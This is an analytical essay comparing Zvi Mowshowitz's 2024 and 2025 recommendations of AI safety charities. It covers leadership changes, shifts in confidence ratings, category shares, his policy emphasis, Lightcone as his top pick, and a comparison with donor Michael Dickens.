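Mowshowitz may have mixed up two organizations that study AI law. In 2024 he recommended the Center for Law and AI Risk, led by Peter Salib, Yonathan Arbel and Kevin Frazier, which paid academics small stipends to move into AI safety. In 2025 he describes the same program in nearly the same words, but attributes it to an "Institute for Law and AI Risk" and names Christoph Winter as its leader. The contact person, Moritz von Knebel, has an email address at the Institute for Law and AI, which has its own entry among the organizations added in 2025.

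Mowshowitz may have combined the two names by mistake, or the institute may have taken over the center's program. The entry's only news is a plan to support an academic for about a year in the hope of creating a permanent professorship in AI safety law. That suggests he had heard from someone since 2024, but he doesn't mention a merger or a change of name.

The count of 68 entries carried over includes the stipend program as one organization under two names. If the program belongs to the Institute for Law and AI instead, the total is still 83, but 67 entries carried over, seven disappeared, and the institute has two entries, as the Effective Institutions Project does.

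Mowshowitz has High confidence in the stipend program, which needs less than $250,000, but Low confidence in the institute, which is seeking much more. A donor who wants to support the stipends should therefore say so and ask who now runs them.

### Leaders

Fifty-four of the 68 continuing entries name the same leaders in both years. Seven, not counting the law program, name entirely new ones. The person listed is sometimes the fundraiser. This may be true of von Knebel, who is listed as the Institute for Law and AI's leader in one entry but as its contact person in the other, where Winter is the leader. The table's last column therefore gives any evidence from the two editions that someone new took over.

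| Organization | 2024 | 2025 | Evidence of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Simeon Campos | Henry Papadatos | Campos was leaving to start a company |
| Talos Network | Cillian Crosson | Chiara Gerosa | Crosson had planned to focus on the Tarbell Center |
| Apart Research | Esben Kran, Jason Schreiber | Jaime Raldua | Kran is now on the board |
| Impact Academy | Sebastian Schmidt | Roy Hagemann, Varun Agarwal | "A lot has turned over" |
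| CEEALAR | Greg Colbourn | Attila Ujvari | Broader purpose, but no mention of a handover |
| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | Grace Meyer | Zach Graves | None |
| Intelligence Rising | Caroline Jeanmaire | Shahar Avin | None |

SaferAI is the only one of the seven for which Mowshowitz says the leader's departure changed his recommendation. SaferAI writes specifications for safe AI and tries to influence European AI policy. In 2024 Mowshowitz based his case for it almost entirely on Campos. He had known Campos for some time and knew about some of Campos's behind-the-scenes work on the EU's AI Act. Campos announced his departure after the 2025 SFF round. Mowshowitz lowered his confidence from High to Low and told donors to reassess SaferAI before giving it a substantial amount. He doesn't criticize Papadatos.

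The change of leader at Talos, which places people in policy organizations, was expected. In 2024 Crosson was running both Talos and the Tarbell journalism program, and Mowshowitz reported that Crosson planned to concentrate on Tarbell. Crosson remains on Talos's board. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, also kept a former leader on its board. Talos and Apart probably lost less experience than Impact Academy, which trains people for technical AI safety work. Impact Academy expanded from India to the whole world while much of the organization changed, and Mowshowitz advises donors to take a fresh look at it.

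Another six organizations changed only some of the names:

- Lightcone went from Oliver Habryka, Raymond Arnold and Ben Pace to Habryka and Rafe Kennedy.
- METR went from Beth Barnes, Emma Abele, Chris Painter and Kit Harris to Barnes and Painter.
- The Safe AI Forum, which runs international conferences, kept Fynn Heide and replaced Conor McGurk with Sophie Thomson.
- The AI Standards Lab kept Koen Holtman and replaced Ariel Gil with Chin Ze Shen.
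- The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative kept Steve Luby but no longer names Paul Edwards.
- Timaeus added Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden to Jesse Hoogland.

These lists are weak evidence that anyone left, because two names identify an organization as well as four.

Mowshowitz's recommendation can also depend more on an organization's staff than on its listed leader. FAI, a think tank that works with Republicans on technology policy, has a new leader listed, but in 2025 he writes mostly about two of its AI specialists, Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball. He often disagrees with both, but credits them with taking risks at important moments. Ball had joined FAI after a period at the White House. By the time of Elmore's interview in 2026, Shapira was giving Ball's affiliation as OpenAI. Donors who want to support FAI because of Mowshowitz's comments should first check who does its AI work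 now.

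## What changed in Mowshowitz's priorities and ratings

Between the two editions, Mowshowitz's confidence in individual policy groups changed more than his emphasis on policy and communications. He became more confident in some of these groups and less confident in others, but policy groups make up about the same share of both lists. In 2025 he called influence on AI policy the most valuable kind of work, praised a book and a scenario written to warn the public, and added a category for groups that want to pause AI or sign a treaty on it. He already held most of these views in 2024.

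### His stated priorities

In 2024, Mowshowitz saw "high value" in organizations that influence the policies of governments or AI companies in the right ways. In 2025, he wrote that he "continued" to see "highest value" in them. Taken literally, policy went from a good option to the best one, but since he wrote "continued", he probably didn't mean to announce a change.

His other priorities stayed the same. He mainly wanted to stop AI from killing everyone, and he valued agent foundations and other technical research outside the mainstream. He gave low priority to talent programs and other "meta-level" work, which supports the field instead of tackling a problem directly, because he thought there was plenty of direct work to fund and expected others to favor meta-level work.

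Mowshowitz changed his mind more between 2021 and 2024 than between the two editions. In his article on the 2024 SFF round, he wrote that he put less emphasis on agent foundations than he had three years earlier. Time had not felt short in 2021, but by 2024 he thought that human-level AI could arrive "scarily soon" and that governments would soon settle the direction of AI regulation. If he is right, research that takes many years is worth less and policy work is more urgent. He kept supporting agent foundations research because he wasn't sure how much time was left. If he did move toward policy, much of the move probably came before the 2024 edition.

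### Shares of the list

The table shows the number of entries in each category and, for 2025, how he rated them. It combines the new treaty category with policy, where those groups were in 2024. RAND's AI analysts have their own category in 2025, but the table puts them under other projects.

| Category | 2024 entries | 2025 entries | High in 2025 | Medium in 2025 | Low in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
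| His own projects | 2 (3%) | 2 (2%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-technical AI research and education | 10 (14%) | 12 (14%) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| AI policy, including treaties | 15 (20%) | 16 (19%) | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Machine-learning alignment research | 11 (15%) | 10 (12%) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Math, decision theory and agent foundations | 6 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Other projects, including technology | 6 (8%) | 5 (6%) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
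| Biological risks | 3 (4%) | 4 (5%) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Donation advisers | 0 | 2 (2%) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regranters | 6 (8%) | 6 (7%) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Talent funnels | 15 (20%) | 19 (23%) | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 83 | 38 | 18 | 27 |

Policy and non-technical work together made up 25 of the 74 entries in 2024 and 28 of the 83 in 2025, or 34% both times. Longview Philanthropy was listed under non-technical work in 2024 but as a donation adviser in 2025, and Mowshowitz removed PauseAI from the 2025 edition. Counting Longview as non-technical work again, or restoring PauseAI, would raise the 2025 share by only about one percentage point.

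However, the number of entries in a category is a poor measure of how much Mowshowitz wants donors to fund it. Talent funnels are the largest category in 2025 and grew the most, but he still gives them low priority.

The ratings are more informative, and they don't show a move toward policy either. In 2025, 16 of the 28 policy and non-technical entries (57%) have a High rating, compared with 15 of 25 (60%) in 2024. In alignment research, the share rose from 6 of 11 (55%) to 7 of 10 (70%). This was partly because he moved Atlas Computing, which had a Low rating, to another category, but he also raised two alignment research ratings and lowered none.

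He also kept his High ratings for all four agent foundations and math groups that had one in 2024. Two of them, Sam Eisenstat's research and Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL, continue work that MIRI once funded. MIRI gave up its agent foundations team when it turned to advocacy, and Mowshowitz thinks other donors should keep that research going. He doesn't expect much from a typical project. For example, he writes that the Topos Institute's work probably "amounts to nothing", but recommends it because the possible benefit is large and he sees little risk of harm.

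### Which confidence levels changed

Mowshowitz gave 55 of the 68 continuing entries the same confidence level in both years. He raised seven and lowered six.

| Organization | 2024 | 2025 | Explanation in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Medium | High | He had seen more of its work, and the political situation had changed |
| AI Standards Lab | Medium | High | It helped with the EU's Code of Practice |
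| Legal Advocacy for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Low | Medium | None |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | Medium | High | It had published good research |
| Transluce | Low | Medium | It had grown to 14 people and had a solid record |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Medium | High | He liked the plans it described to him privately |
| Tarbell Center | Low | Medium | None |
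| SaferAI | High | Low | Its leader was leaving |
| Center for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Medium | Low | Moderate requests, large size and Britain's limited reach |
| Simon Institute | Medium | Low | None |
| Safe AI Forum | Medium | Low | None |
| Talos Network | Medium | Low | None |
| Convergence Analysis | Medium | Low | None, though he says more people now do similar work |

Mowshowitz changed his ratings for seven of the 13 policy groups that stayed on the list, but for only six of the other 55 entries.

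As a result, few policy groups still have a Medium rating. In 2024, Mowshowitz rated seven High, seven Medium and one Low. In 2025, he rated eight High, two Medium and six Low. He downgraded four of the six groups now rated Low, and the other two, the Institute for Law and AI and the Macrostrategy Research Institute, are new to the list.

These figures follow the printed labels, and one label is probably wrong. Mowshowitz gives the Existential Risk Observatory a Medium rating but writes in the comment that he has "bumped them down to low confidence", because its earlier record is less informative to donors now that the group has changed direction. If the comment is right, he lowered seven ratings, and seven policy groups now have a Low rating.

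Old information probably explains some of the downgrades. Mowshowitz's comments on the Safe AI Forum and the Talos Network are nearly the same in both editions, and he had warned that he would be less confident in groups he hadn't heard from since 2024. But SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which prepares for pandemics, kept their Medium ratings even though his comments on them also hardly changed.

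He may have been harder on policy groups because their influence is difficult to observe. In both editions he writes that he relies especially on track records in this area, and that most think tanks on most topics are largely a waste of money. He wishes he understood better what makes conferences like the Safe AI Forum's matter. He says the Simon Institute is even harder to judge because it works mostly with the United Nations. He approves of its new focus on China, so he is unlikely to have lowered its rating because he disliked its direction.

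By contrast, he could check some of the work IAPS and the AI Standards Lab had done. He had been reading posts by IAPS's leader, Peter Wildeford, and found them useful. The AI Standards Lab had worked on the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act.

### A turn toward Washington?

Some of the ratings suggest that Mowshowitz now cares more about Washington. All four policy groups he downgraded work mainly on Britain, the EU or international diplomacy. He raised IAPS, which has Republican contacts, and kept the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) at High. He describes those two as the only solid leads on the Republican side.

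His explanation for CLTR, which tries to influence British policy on extreme risks, fits this reading best. In 2024, Mowshowitz called it "clearly" a solid choice despite how much money it needed. A year later, he worried that it asked the government for too little, and he had doubts about the change of government in Britain and whether Britain could affect what happens elsewhere. He still recommends CLTR to donors who believe in lobbying through Britain and don't mind the large budget.

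Yet he was already interested in reaching Republicans in 2024, when he wrote that FAI could talk to them in their own language and that the field badly needed better contacts with them. FAI's rating didn't change, and in 2025 he complained at greater length about its staff, saying Dean Ball's arguments were sometimes "infuriating". He recommends FAI partly because there are so few alternatives.

He also judged some European work more favorably. The AI Standards Lab rose to High largely because of its work for the EU. The Future Society, which works on AI standards and governance, kept its High rating, and he added that it had substantially improved the Code of Practice when few others were working on it. SaferAI lost its High rating because its leader changed, not because of its work on EU policy. CLTR's downgrade is the only one he attributes even partly to geography. He probably became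 more interested in groups with access to Republicans, but the ratings don't show that he gave up on policy work elsewhere.

### MIRI and the treaty category

In 2024, Mowshowitz listed MIRI with the other policy groups. In 2025, he moved it to a new category for organizations connected with pausing AI or a strong international treaty. The only other group in that category is the Existential Risk Observatory.

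MIRI was already campaigning for a halt to AI progress when the 2024 edition came out, because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025 its leaders published a book making this case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz calls the book at least a modest success, but his recommendation otherwise barely changed. He rates MIRI High in both years because he respects its record and thinks its staff should be able to pursue the strategy they believe in, even when he disagrees with it. He tells donors to support MIRI only if they share its views.

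The new category makes these groups easier to find, but it doesn't mean Mowshowitz now favors an immediate pause. He does write in 2025 that it would be good to have the technical ability to pause AI and that too few people are working on it. That goes a little further than in 2024, when he mainly praised supporters of a pause for speaking up.

He was also pleased with other efforts to warn people about AI. He thought the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* had greatly improved public discussion. He had seen Palisade Research's demonstrations several times and thought they had mattered. Both groups already had High ratings in 2024, but he had based those mostly on the people and the idea, and by 2025 he could point to results. The Tarbell Center is the only communications group whose rating he raised, though he still wasn't sure that the field needed more journalism fellowships.

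### Lightcone as the top pick

In 2024, Mowshowitz recommended Lightcone highly but did not call it the best choice on the list. In 2025, he named it his top pick across all categories, not counting donations to himself.

In both years, Mowshowitz wrote that losing LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical research) or Lighthaven would be a serious mistake. In 2024 he was most concerned about LessWrong, but in 2025 he wrote much more about Lighthaven. He calls it by far the best event venue he has seen and argues that its many nooks and pathways lead to better conversations. Because of his ties to Lightcone, his opinion is well informed but not independent.

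Lightcone fits awkwardly with Mowshowitz's stated priorities. It doesn't try to change government policy, and most of its value comes from helping other people think, meet and publish, which is close to the meta-level work he says he gives low priority. He answers that Lightcone greatly multiplies what others can do, though he admits the same is true of several other groups on the list. His enthusiasm seems to have lasted, since he named Lightcone Commons in the title of his December 2026 update.

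### Talent funnels

Mowshowitz became somewhat less skeptical of talent funnels. In 2024, he saw no shortage of good people except in leadership and management, but he thought the field lacked the ability to put them to good use. In 2025, he dropped the point about putting people to good use and wrote that training people could multiply the effect of a donation. The donations he expected from AI company employees could also help pay the people these programs train. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

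He also thinks AI companies may hire every strong safety candidate they can find. That gives training programs more to do, but it also creates a new risk that some of the people they train will make AI more powerful instead of safer. He therefore prefers programs that are careful not to become recruiting channels for the companies. He still guesses that there are enough talent funnels and that they get too much money.

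His ratings barely reflect the softer tone. Of the 14 talent funnels that stayed in the category, Tarbell's rating rose, Talos's fell and the other 12 stayed the same. Principles of Intelligence, for example, is still rated Low, although he now considers it a better bet than many of its rivals. It takes relatively senior people, and most of them find positions without further help. The category has two more High ratings than in 2024, but both went to newcomers, CFAR and the Bramble Center.

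### A donor who puts policy first

Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed many of the same organizations in both years, is much more committed to policy than Mowshowitz. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he argues that advocacy is far more neglected than technical research and that the best goal is a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He doesn't expect a ban, but he thinks every other plan is worse because nobody knows how to write milder rules that would prevent extinction. Mowshowitz no longer lists PauseAI US, but Dickens planned to give it $40,000 because it organizes protests and letter-writing campaigns and gets no money from grantmakers.

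Like Mowshowitz, Dickens says his priorities had mostly stayed the same since 2024, and he also thinks highly of MIRI and Palisade. But Dickens became less worried about the Existential Risk Observatory being based in the Netherlands, because he had given too little weight to its articles in international media, while Mowshowitz became less confident in the group because it was moving away from that kind of work.

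Dickens and Mowshowitz also judge policy groups differently. Dickens relies heavily on the groups' publications. In 2024 he ruled out CLTR because he found its reports vague and too willing to trust AI companies. Mowshowitz expressed a milder version of that worry a year later. Dickens also ruled out The Future Society because he thought its publications had almost nothing to do with extinction. Mowshowitz gave it a High rating because sources he found credible said it had improved the EU's AI Act. A group's reports may not show that kind of influence, but donors often can't check what Mowshowitz's contacts told him.

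They also disagree about Lightcone. Dickens reasoned in 2024 that Lightcone makes many kinds of AI safety work a little better, so it is a good choice for donors who don't know which kind matters most. He thought policy work mattered most, so he preferred to give directly to policy groups. Mowshowitz also sees the highest value in policy work, but would still give the next dollar to Lightcone.
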